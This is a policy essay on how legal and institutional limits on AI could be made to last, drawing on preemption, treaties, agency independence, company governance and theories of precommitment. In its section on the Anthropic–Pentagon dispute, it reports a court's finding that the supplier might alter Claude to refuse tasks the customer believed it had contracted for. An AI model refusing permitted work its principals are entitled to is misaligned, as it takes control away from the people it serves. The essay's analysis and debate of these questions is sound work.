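Trahan has since proposed a different approach. On November 19 she released a summary of an updated bill, but not yet the full text, according to Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast reports that in the summary she proposes floor preemption, a federal minimum that overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. The federal minimum wage works this way. A state may require more than $7.25 an hour, and it is easy to tell which of two wages is higher.

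Safety laws are harder to rank. The July bill would make the very largest developers hire a federally licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. A state might require reports every three months but accept unlicensed auditors. Its law would be stricter about frequency but weaker about independence. A court that compared the two laws as wholes would have to decide which matters more. If it compared them provision by provision, the developer would need both a licensed verifier and a report every three months. Federal health privacy rules, which also leave stricter state laws in place, address this problem by defining "more stringent", and an AI bill could do the same.

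The November 3 elections made the new approach more likely to succeed. Democrats won both houses of Congress (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan many AI bills from January. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and has narrower preemption.

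No state or federal AI law changed on election night, and Trump keeps the veto (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). The day after the vote, Hashim estimated that the Democrats would have up to 56 senators and 261 representatives. Even with those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. The executive order, the task force and the FTC's proposal don't depend on Congress. H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

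A broad moratorium on state AI laws now looks very unlikely before 2029. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will outlast the midterms, even if a federal standard follows. But a federal floor, which would let states set stricter limits, would be no more permanent than a moratorium, because a later Congress could forbid those stricter limits by ordinary statute.

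### One national rule or many state ones

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends the FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The argument is strongest for rules on how companies build AI. A company normally trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it must satisfy the strictest state or stay out of that state's market. If it follows California's rule everywhere, Californians have in effect chosen a rule for Texans, who have no vote in California. If two states require incompatible tests, the company must pay for both, which a small company may be unable to afford. A state that tolerates a dangerous model can also put its neighbors at risk.

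Defenders of state laws answer that the realistic alternative has often been no law at all. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Brad Carson, who leads ARI, told Roll Call that state lawmakers have been a "backstop" while Congress stalled. States can also learn from one another. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that one state may try an experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". Colorado's first AI law is a small example, since legislators there could rewrite it before other states had copied it.

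However, experimentation doesn't by itself make a rule legitimate. Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that American writers treat the variety of state laws as a sign of democratic consent when often nobody has consented. Governments adopt automated systems without a vote, and the people affected can't refuse them and have rights only after they are harmed. This is a fair criticism of the states but a weak case for preemption, because a federal rule could have the same defect.

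The case for uniformity is much weaker for deployment limits. Hospitals in Ohio and Oregon can follow different rules on AI diagnosis, as they already do on much else, without anyone having to retrain a model. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this distinction between building AI and using it. Its weakness is that it takes over the states' role in catastrophic risk before federal oversight exists to replace it.

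### A Corwin-style shield for state laws

Supporters of state limits might want more than a savings clause that the next Congress can delete. Following the Corwin wording, they could propose this amendment:

"No amendment shall be made to the Constitution which will authorize or give to ..."

Suppose 38 states ratify the shield, and one of them has put the loan rule in its own constitution. Congress then passes an ordinary act barring states from requiring human review of automated loan decisions. A bank stops its reviews, and the state sues. The court would find that Congress had power to pass the act, since lending is commerce, and that the shield doesn't forbid the act, since it forbids only amendments. The bank would win, and the state's constitutional rule would not bind it.

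The same wording made more sense in 1861, when opponents of slavery seemed to need an amendment to give Congress power over it in the states. Congress can preempt a state AI law without an amendment. The state's lawyers could argue that the shield must have some effect and therefore implies that Congress lacks this power. But to agree, a judge would have to let a sentence that mentions only future amendments override the modern reading of the commerce power, under which Congress regulates banks, airlines and home-grown marijuana.

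To protect state AI limits from federal law, an amendment would have to take power away from Congress, with wording such as "Congress shall have no power to displace a State's laws on the use of AI systems." This would be harder to pass than the Corwin Amendment because, unless the states called for a convention, Congress would have to vote to give up authority it already uses.

The convention of 1787 considered protecting state powers from both federal laws and constitutional amendments. In July, Roger Sherman proposed that the national legislature should not interfere in matters of "internal police" that concerned only the states. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania objected that some internal measures, such as issuing paper money, harm citizens of other states, and the delegates rejected the proposal by eight states to two. Sherman's September motion to protect the same matters from constitutional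 amendments also failed. Justia groups that motion with the Corwin Amendment as attempts to limit what amendments may do. A useful shield for state AI limits would more closely resemble the July proposal, which would have restrained ordinary laws. Morris's objection also applies to AI, since a service that one state permits can affect people in all the others.

### How a real shield has worked for alcohol

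The Constitution already contains something like a shield for state limits on alcohol. The second section of the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition in 1933, banned bringing alcohol into any state in violation of that state's laws. States could stay dry, and several did for decades.

The protection had gaps. In 1984 Congress decided to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, argued that the Twenty-First Amendment left drinking ages to the states. The Supreme Court upheld the condition in 1987, reasoning that a state could turn down the money. By 1988 every state had complied. The Court has also let federal antitrust law override California's rules on wine prices, and in 2005 it struck down state laws that favored in-state wineries.

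An AI shield would face similar pressure. Congress could offer broadband or highway money to states that lifted their limits, and federal courts could still reject limits that favored local companies. The shield also would not let states limit the federal government's own use of AI. If Nebraska banned AI from any role in nuclear decisions, the ban would not bind US Strategic Command, which has its headquarters there. The Supremacy Clause itself bars states from regulating federal functions, so removing a power of Congress would not lift that bar.

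Congress could take the more modest step of protecting state AI limits by statute, without a constitutional amendment, as it did for state insurance law. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1944 that insurance is interstate commerce, Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which leaves most insurance regulation to the states. Under the act, a federal law generally does not override a state's insurance law unless the federal law specifically relates to insurance. Congress can make exceptions at any time and has made some, but the arrangement has lasted more than 80 years, and state insurance regulators and many insurers have wanted to keep it. A similar statute for AI would last only as long as it had defenders like these.

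### Montana's right to compute

A shield for state AI laws would protect laws that permit AI use as well as laws that restrict it. In 2025 Montana passed a "right to compute" law, under which state and local governments may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a very demanding test. The law also requires some precautions when AI controls critical infrastructure. As an ordinary statute, it cannot stop Montana's next legislature from passing restrictions, and under the Supremacy Clause it cannot stop Congress either.

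With the power-removing shield in place, Montana could even expressly authorize a use of AI that Congress wanted to ban nationwide, such as fully automated decisions on medical treatment. The shield would then block the federal ban in Montana, because the ban would displace the state's authorization. The Corwin Amendment likewise left the choice about slavery to each state, for the benefit of those that allowed it.

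Drafters could avoid this by shielding only a state's "limits" on AI. Congress could then add restrictions but not remove a state's own, which amounts to floor preemption with constitutional protection.

| What the shield provides | Can Congress override a state's ban? | Can Congress ban what a state permits? |
|---|---|---|
| No amendment may let Congress interfere with state AI laws | Yes | Yes |
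| Congress may not displace state AI laws | No | No |
| Congress may not displace state limits on AI | No | Yes |

The one-way version requires judges to decide what counts as a limit. Suppose a state lets AI systems prescribe medicine if they pass a yearly test, and protects the companies whose systems pass from being sued. The test restricts the companies, while the legal protection helps them. If Congress later let injured patients sue, the companies would argue that the test and the protection were a single bargain, so the shield against federal law covered both.

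## Limits held by agencies, treaties, contracts and company charters

Congress could end state insurance regulation, which has survived largely because regulators and insurers have defended it. This is institutional entrenchment, in which a rule lasts because some body has the power and the interest to defend it. An independent agency, a group of treaty partners, a supplier with a contract, or the trustees who choose a company's directors could defend an AI limit in the same way. Several such defenders have faced serious tests since 2023, and most lost.

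### Why powerful people obey rules at all

In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) asks why a popular president would obey a constitutional limit that blocks something most voters want. Pointing to the courts doesn't answer this, because we would still have to explain why people with armies obey judges. James Madison doubted that written rights could restrain a majority. If a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, he wrote, "no written prohibitions on earth" would stop them from suspending the right to challenge one's detention in court. He proposed giving power to people who would have their own reasons to protect the rule.

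Levinson argues that this works only if the people who hold the power want to keep the rule, and if the arrangement that gives them the power is hard for opponents to change. The Federalists failed to meet the second condition. After losing the election of 1800, they tried to hold on to the judiciary, but Thomas Jefferson's party repealed their new judiciary act, began impeaching Federalist judges and frightened the Supreme Court into caution.

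Opponents do often leave such bodies alone, for several reasons. Everyone benefits from having a settled way to resolve disputes, and replacing it is hard. Parties that expect to alternate in power may each tolerate an independent court or central bank so that the other will do the same. Interest groups that have learned to work with an agency don't want to start again with a new one. Some policies also create their own supporters. A tax deduction for mortgage interest gives homeowners a reason to defend it, and a local smoking ban gains support as smokers quit or move away.

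Levinson also argues, more tentatively, that a body that makes many decisions will usually last longer than a single policy would. A group that loses one decision may win the next, so it has a reason to keep the body. An agency with only one task, such as enforcing a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons, lacks this protection, because opponents of the ban would lose nothing by abolishing the agency. It would have more supporters if it also certified AI products that companies wanted to sell.

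On this account, formal entrenchment is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to last. The legal scholar Josh Chafetz replied that this leaves out political morality, since some people follow constitutional rules because they feel obliged to. He is probably right, but someone designing an AI limit can influence officials' interests more than their sense of obligation.

### Agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

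Congress used to protect regulators by restricting the president's power to fire them. The Federal Trade Commission has five seats with seven-year terms, and its statute allows the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), and Congress gave similar protection to dozens of other agencies.

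In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ordered her reinstatement. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, and that the president can answer to voters for how officials use that power only if he can fire them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Constitution has no clause on the president's removal power and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

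The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that it probably applies to any commission that makes binding rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues in federal court. A federal AI commission would need at least one of these powers to enforce anything. The president could therefore fire members who defended an AI limit, without a vote in Congress. The Senate would have to confirm their replacements, but the president could leave the seats empty. When the FTC voted in July 2026 to seek comments on its statement against state AI laws, it had no Democratic members left.

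On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, it voted five to four to deny the government's request for a stay in the dispute over removing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the majority placed the Fed among bodies that do not exercise executive power. The justices relied on the Fed's resemblance to the early national banks, and a new AI agency would have no such history.

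Congress can still use procedural requirements to make an agency's rules harder to undo, and the Court has not questioned the usual notice-and-comment requirements. Levinson cites research suggesting that Democrats in Congress passed the 1946 law that established those requirements partly to protect New Deal policies from the Republican president they expected to be elected next.

The Congressional Research Service suggests two further tools, a minimum number of members present and a supermajority vote. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and weakening a limit takes four votes, so at least one member from the other party has to agree. If the president fires both members from the other party, the remaining three can't weaken the limit. But if enforcement also takes four votes, they can't enforce it either. Congress would do better to require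 four votes to weaken a limit and two to enforce it. Even then, the president could fire any member who voted for enforcement.

*Slaughter* concerns the federal government's separation of powers, so it does not give governors the same control over state agencies. California's privacy agency, which regulates automated decisions, keeps whatever independence state law gives it.

### Asking Congress before each deployment

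Another way to restrain the president is to require the executive branch to get permission before it uses AI in the most dangerous ways. O'Keefe (2026) proposes this in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. The proposal is modeled on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse illegal orders, and may do so out of conscience or fear of prosecution. An AI system that replaced a whole department could obey every order, even illegal ones, so its design might matter as much as the choice of the department's head.

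The process would have four steps:

1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home, and bans AI from them by default.
2. An agency builds and tests a system, which the ban allows.
3. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal, with test results, safeguards and a list of who may use the system and for what.
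4. Congress negotiates changes and passes a law that permits that system alone.

Congress would also approve some low-risk systems in advance. Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and vendors who helped them, could face civil and criminal penalties. A new congressional office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, would examine the proposals.

Despite the name, approval would come from both houses and the president through ordinary legislation, not from the Senate alone. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress generally must act this way to change people's legal rights and duties. A later Congress could repeal the whole scheme through the same process, and O'Keefe accepts that the scheme could not bind Congress on the scope of future approvals.

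The scheme might still last longer than a plain ban. A president who wanted one particular system could ask for an exception instead of attacking the whole law, and the new office and its committees would have an interest in keeping their role. O'Keefe concedes that a polarized and often gridlocked Congress could keep useful systems out of government. Gridlock would help someone who mainly wants the ban to hold, because the ban stays until Congress acts.

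The greater danger is a Congress that approves everything. Levinson doubts Madison's expectation that the branches would compete for power, since politicians usually care more about their policies than about their institution. When the president's party controls both houses, its members may see little reason to refuse approval. Congress has not adopted the proposal, so nobody knows how closely members would examine a system their own president wanted.

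### Treaties and the right to leave

If a country breaks a limit set by treaty, the other members can protest or retaliate. But most arms treaties let members leave, and leaving is often easier than joining. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from several without asking the Senate. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal in May 2020 without giving that notice.

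The Mine Ban Convention of 1997, which prohibits antipersonnel landmines, has stricter withdrawal rules than many treaties. A country must explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council, then wait six months. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over. Five countries gave notice of withdrawal in 2025.

| Country | Parliament's vote to leave (lower house in Poland) | Withdrawal took effect |
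|---|---|---|
| Latvia | April 16, 2025: 66 to 14 | December 27, 2025 |
| Lithuania | May 8, 2025: 107 to 0 | December 27, 2025 |
| Estonia | June 4, 2025: 81 to 1 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | June 19, 2025: 157 to 18 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | June 25, 2025: 413 to 15 | February 20, 2026 |

In March 2025, the defense ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the treaty banning landmines. They said that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown considerably and that their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, gave similar reasons. Humanitarian groups objected that most landmine victims are civilians and that the departures would weaken the ban elsewhere.

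A supermajority rule would have made little difference, because every vote passed with more than four-fifths of the yes and no votes. Latvia's 66 yes votes were, however, one short of two-thirds of all members of its parliament. Russia never joined the convention, so the five countries got no Russian restraint in return for their own.

Ukraine could not withdraw because it was already at war. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the convention instead. The text does not provide for suspension, and several members objected. The wartime clause therefore hindered the country under attack but not the neighbors that left in time. Under an AI weapons treaty with the same clause, a government that expected a war could leave before the war started, although its rivals would get six months' warning.

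No such treaty exists yet. On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. A nonbinding text would need no withdrawal clause, because a government could stop following it.

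In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the main international statement on AI and nuclear weapons, but neither country's legislature voted on it, and a later leader of either country could abandon it without a vote or a waiting period.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit a government's use of AI by contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

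Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use, but that a private company should not decide which lawful military operations may go ahead. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered data about Americans.

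The talks failed in February 2026. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The government designated the company a supply chain risk under two legal provisions, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in March and ruled against it permanently on August 27. She called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Under the ruling, the Pentagon may reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but it may not order other agencies to cut ties with the company or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

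The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon believed the contract authorized. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). By mid-October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), but the ruling stands unless that court or the Supreme Court intervenes.

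Katsas's reasoning makes it harder for suppliers to defend a limit. A company can enforce a contract term more easily if it can build the term into the model, but the majority treated that ability as a reasonable ground for excluding the company. Anthropic's refusal kept its own product out of uses it opposed, and Lin's ruling gives suppliers some protection from punishment for refusing, but neither stops the Pentagon from pursuing the same uses with another company's model.

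OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days of the breakdown. It accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control. OpenAI added that the contract refers to those rules as they stood in 2026, so a later change in the law would not loosen it. Any protection this gives lasts only as long as the contract, which the federal government can usually end for its own convenience, without a vote in Congress.

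### Who controls the companies

A company's limits depend on who can replace its directors. Both Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Each also gives an unusual body power over the board. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI has the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business.

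| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the company's board | Elects some directors, with its share designed to grow to a majority | Appoints all directors and can remove them |
| Financial interest | Trustees own no shares | About 26 percent of the company after its October 2025 reorganization |
| Who chooses its members | The trustees | The Foundation's own board |
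| Who can take its power away | Stockholders, by a large supermajority, without the trustees' consent | The company's board and stockholders, but probably only with the Foundation's consent |

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can remove the protection that Anthropic's trust provides, and stockholders are the people most likely to lose money when trustees put safety first. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it called this power a failsafe, because the design was experimental and might need correcting. The required supermajority rises as the trust's power grows, but the 2023 description did not give the percentages.

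The OpenAI Foundation looks harder to remove. Delaware law generally gives holders of a special class of shares their own vote on changes that would harm their rights. The Foundation also has a safety committee that can halt a model's release. However, after the 2025 reorganization, almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and they might be slow to overrule decisions they had just helped make. The arrangement is therefore weaker on Levinson's first condition, that the people with the power must want to use it.

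OpenAI's earlier structure faced a severe test on November 17, 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board clearly had the legal power to do this, but the company was worth little without its staff. Nearly all employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him left the board. Anthropic's trust has not had a comparable public fight, so it is unclear whether its trustees could win one.

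### Voluntary limits that companies revised

Most company limits are in policies that managers or directors can change without asking stockholders. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025.

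Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, said that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together, including on national security. Google's new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, which leaves room for much military work. Human Rights Watch replied that the change showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

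Google's employees had been the main defenders of the 2018 limit, but by 2025 their position was weaker. In 2024, the company fired about 50 people over protests against its cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. In May 2025, about a week before it first released a model under a stricter security standard, the company narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the model. Anthropic described this as a clarification, while critics saw it as changing the standard just before having to meet it.

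Anthropic made a much larger revision in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to hold back by itself. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it promises regular risk reports and a public plan for improving safety. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone. The company had hoped its policy would encourage similar commitments and government rules, but these had not developed as far as it wanted.

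Kaplan's argument is reasonable if a pause would let less careful developers take the lead. But competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. In the same month, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms despite the likely consequences. One possible explanation is that many of its employees and customers supported the refusal, whereas a pause in training would have threatened the whole business.

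*The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist, criticizes Anthropic's constitution, a long document that sets out how Claude should behave. It compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose tolerant policies depended on his own judgment and did not bind his successors. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document, and can rewrite it. The essay calls documents of this kind "memos", though it credits the company with thinking seriously about the danger of concentrated power, including its own.

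As a first step, the essay proposes an outside board of five to seven members that could delay any deployment by 90 days. Either a board vote or an employee petition could start the delay. Anthropic would give the board access to its safety tests and internal deliberations under a contract that the company could not rewrite by itself. Anthropic could also promise to accept outside review on the condition that OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same. This would partly answer Kaplan's objection, since Anthropic would not have to slow down alone, but developers outside the agreement could still press ahead.

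## Whether AI limits should be entrenched at all

A country could abandon an AI limit once it became burdensome, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause training. Supporters of entrenchment want to prevent this through precommitment, where people restrict their own later choices because they expect to choose badly. The usual example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without swimming to his death.

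### The case for binding later majorities

The argument for entrenching an AI limit has four premises:

1. Some uses of AI could do harm that no later law can repair.
2. A later majority may allow those uses out of panic, out of rivalry with another country, or under pressure from people who profit.
3. People today can judge those uses better than that majority will.
4. A rule that they entrench today will still hold when the pressure comes.

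A mistaken nuclear launch is the clearest example of irreparable harm. Most uses of AI risk harm that can be remedied. If an AI system wrongly rejects loan applicants, a legislature can ban it the next year and courts can order compensation. The argument from irreparable harm therefore supports entrenching only a few limits.

The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulises revisitado* ("Ulysses Revisited"), describes several ways people abandon good plans. One is through passion, as when someone decides to take a taxi home from a party but gets drunk and becomes convinced that driving is safe. A government that expected a missile attack might likewise persuade itself that an unproven AI system was ready.

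People may also change their minds just because a date gets closer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benefit *t* years away feels worth 1/(1 + *t*) of its full value. A government can deploy a military AI system in five years for a benefit of 100, or test it for one more year and get 150. Today the early option feels worth 100/6, about 17, and the later one 150/7, about 21, so the government plans to do the extra testing. Five years later, it compares 100 now with 150/2, or 75, and skips the testing.

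Rivalry creates a different problem, because rivals find it hard to believe each other's promises. Two nuclear powers might both prefer to keep humans in charge, while each fears that the other will automate to respond faster. An entrenched ban would reassure a rival more than one that could be repealed next week, provided the rival can check compliance, which is difficult with software. Elster adds that dictators cannot bind themselves this way, because they keep the power to change their minds. In the 1980s, Chinese farmers could not be sure that their leaders would let them keep their profits, so they often spent the money instead of reinvesting it. An American constitutional ban might therefore reassure China more than any Chinese law could reassure the United States.

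Pressure from people who profit may be easiest to resist early. Some people in Norway's government opposed even exploring for oil north of the 62nd parallel, because they thought a discovery would create irresistible pressure to extract it. They lost, and Elster reports that events proved them right. A tested AI command system could create similar pressure to deploy it, which is a weakness in O'Keefe's proposal, since it would let agencies build and test systems before asking Congress to approve them.

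The premise that people today can judge better than a later majority is the weakest of the four. Ulysses had good reason to trust his earlier self, because the goddess Circe had told him what the Sirens would do. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer is much less clear with AI than in Homer, because the later majority may be frightened but will know far more about the systems.

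Strict procedures seem to make amendments rarer, and Palau's nuclear clause delayed a military agreement for more than ten years. But judges and presidents have also found ways around such rules, so an entrenched AI limit might not hold.

### Elster's second thoughts

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster treated some democratic institutions as forms of self-binding. His friend, the historian Jens Arup Seip, objected that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster calls this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

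The French constitution of 1791 is an example of binding others. It barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometers of the legislature without its consent. The king had no part in writing this restriction, which followed his threatening the assembly with troops two years earlier.

Elster also imagines a constitutional assembly in which 51 percent favor strong property rights but expect to lose public support. They use their majority to require a 67 percent vote for any change. This is one group holding on to a temporary advantage, not a society controlling itself. Supporters of an AI limit could be in the same position just after a disaster.

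The people who write a constitution also often share the passions it should restrain. In Bulgaria in 1991, hostility toward the Turkish minority was widespread, including in the assembly that wrote the new constitution. Elster finds that this constitution protected minorities less than any other new constitution in Eastern Europe. He concludes that constitution-makers may guard against sudden passions but not against lasting ones. Similarly, a Congress that already sees AI as a race with China is unlikely to entrench limits on that race.

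Elster concludes that controlling passion, the main reason for individuals to bind themselves, is the least important reason for constitutional constraints. He ranks stability first because people and parties plan better when the basic rules don't change. That gives AI limits little special support, because an entrenched right to use AI would be just as stable.

These doubts weaken the comparison with Ulysses more than the case for entrenchment itself. Nearly every law restrains people who didn't vote for it, and some of those people benefit. But without the comparison, supporters can't say they are only holding later voters to those voters' own better judgment, so they have to show that the limit protects people from serious harm.

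### Whether the past may rule the present

The best-known objection to binding later generations comes from a September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, in which Jefferson wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property without destroying it. Using a French table of deaths, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and law expires after that time. With modern life expectancy, the same method would probably give more than 30 years.

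Jefferson expected the reply that the living can always repeal an old law. He answered that representation is unequal, factions capture legislatures and bribery corrupts them, so a law with a time limit is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal." Entrenchment strengthens his objection because it deliberately adds another obstacle to repeal.

Madison replied the following February, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that some burdens are fair to pass on. A debt that pays for repelling an invasion benefits people not yet born, so they can reasonably help repay it. He also feared that regular expiry would create factions, unsettle property and risk a period with no government. He thought people tacitly assent to old laws by living under them without objecting.

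A ban on AI control of nuclear weapons, like Madison's war debt, would mostly benefit later generations. Jefferson's principle that the living may use the earth but not destroy it also supports the ban, since it gives them no right to run a large risk of nuclear war. These arguments do not justify entrenching a ban on AI prescribing medicine, because later generations could decide that question for themselves without losing anything permanent.

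Tacit consent is a weaker defense of entrenchment than of ordinary law. *Amendment*, a comment on an article by the historian Jill Lepore, bases the tacit consent of later generations on their legal ability to change the constitution. If 60 percent of voters want to lift an AI limit but a two-thirds rule stops them, the limit's survival doesn't show that they consent to it. Under an unamendable clause, voters would have no legal way to lift the limit, so their silence couldn't count as consent.

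### Disagreement and fallibility

*Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) sets out and answers the objections of the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Waldron points out that Ulysses is one man with one settled plan, whereas citizens continue to disagree in good faith. When a later majority rejects an old rule, it is usually because the balance of opinion has shifted, not because people have become irrational. For example, the defense analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin were not panicking when they argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated nuclear response because new missiles leave a president too little time to decide, though they may well be wrong.

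Waldron also notes that Ulysses gave his crew an exact order, while judges who enforce a constitution have to interpret abstract words, so they exercise their own judgment and do not simply carry out the voters' instructions. This objection applies strongly to a clause about whether an AI system "decides". Waldron thinks a compulsory delay would deal with panic and leave majority rule intact.

Kis accepts both differences from the Ulysses story but not Waldron's conclusion. Elected representatives also disagree with many voters and use their own judgment, so the same reasoning would count against parliaments, which Waldron supports. Kis argues that even people who are always rational can have good reason to commit themselves to a procedure, because some procedures are more likely to produce correct decisions. This is a good defense of fixed rules about how to decide, but it gives less support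 to a fixed ban, which settles the answer in advance.

Because lawmakers make mistakes, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg considers the power to correct laws one of democracy's main strengths. An unamendable law, in her view, treats the people who wrote it as infallible. She argues that people have often entrenched laws for strategic or unjust purposes, and that entrenchment tends to move change from legislatures to courts, as happened when Honduran judges set aside the ban on presidential re-election. In *Should Progressive Constitutionalism Embrace Popular Constitutionalism?*, she also argues against supermajority rules.

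A supporter of AI limits can answer that a fallible society should be most careful about mistakes it cannot correct. That is true, but an entrenched limit may also be a mistake that society cannot correct.

Many democracies also write constitutions for purposes other than entrenchment. Versteeg and Zackin use data on democratic national and state constitutions to challenge the common theory that entrenching broad principles is a central purpose of a constitution. Voters can instead write detailed instructions into a constitution and update them often, which lets them control officials without binding later voters.

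### The Corwin Amendment and the search for a neutral test

Supporters of the Corwin Amendment could have used the same four premises in 1861. They could have warned of disunion and civil war, which nobody could undo. They feared a later majority of free states, perhaps stirred up by abolitionists. They thought they understood the danger, and they hoped an amendment would hold. Albert uses the amendment to show that Article V can serve "less noble ends" as well as protect rights. A high threshold for adoption would not have screened it out, since it won a two-thirds vote in both houses.

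A neutral test would separate good uses of entrenchment from bad ones without depending on who is right about the policy. The table shows how three candidate tests apply.

| Does the rule... | Corwin Amendment | Ban on AI nuclear decisions | Ban on AI prescribing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm that nobody can undo? | Supporters could say so, but slavery did such harm every day | Yes | For some patients, though it may also cost lives |
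| Protect people without a vote? | No, it kept them enslaved | Yes, including children and foreigners | To some extent, mainly children |
| Protect the power to choose again? | Only for voters in each state | Yes, by reducing the risk of a war that ends self-government | No |

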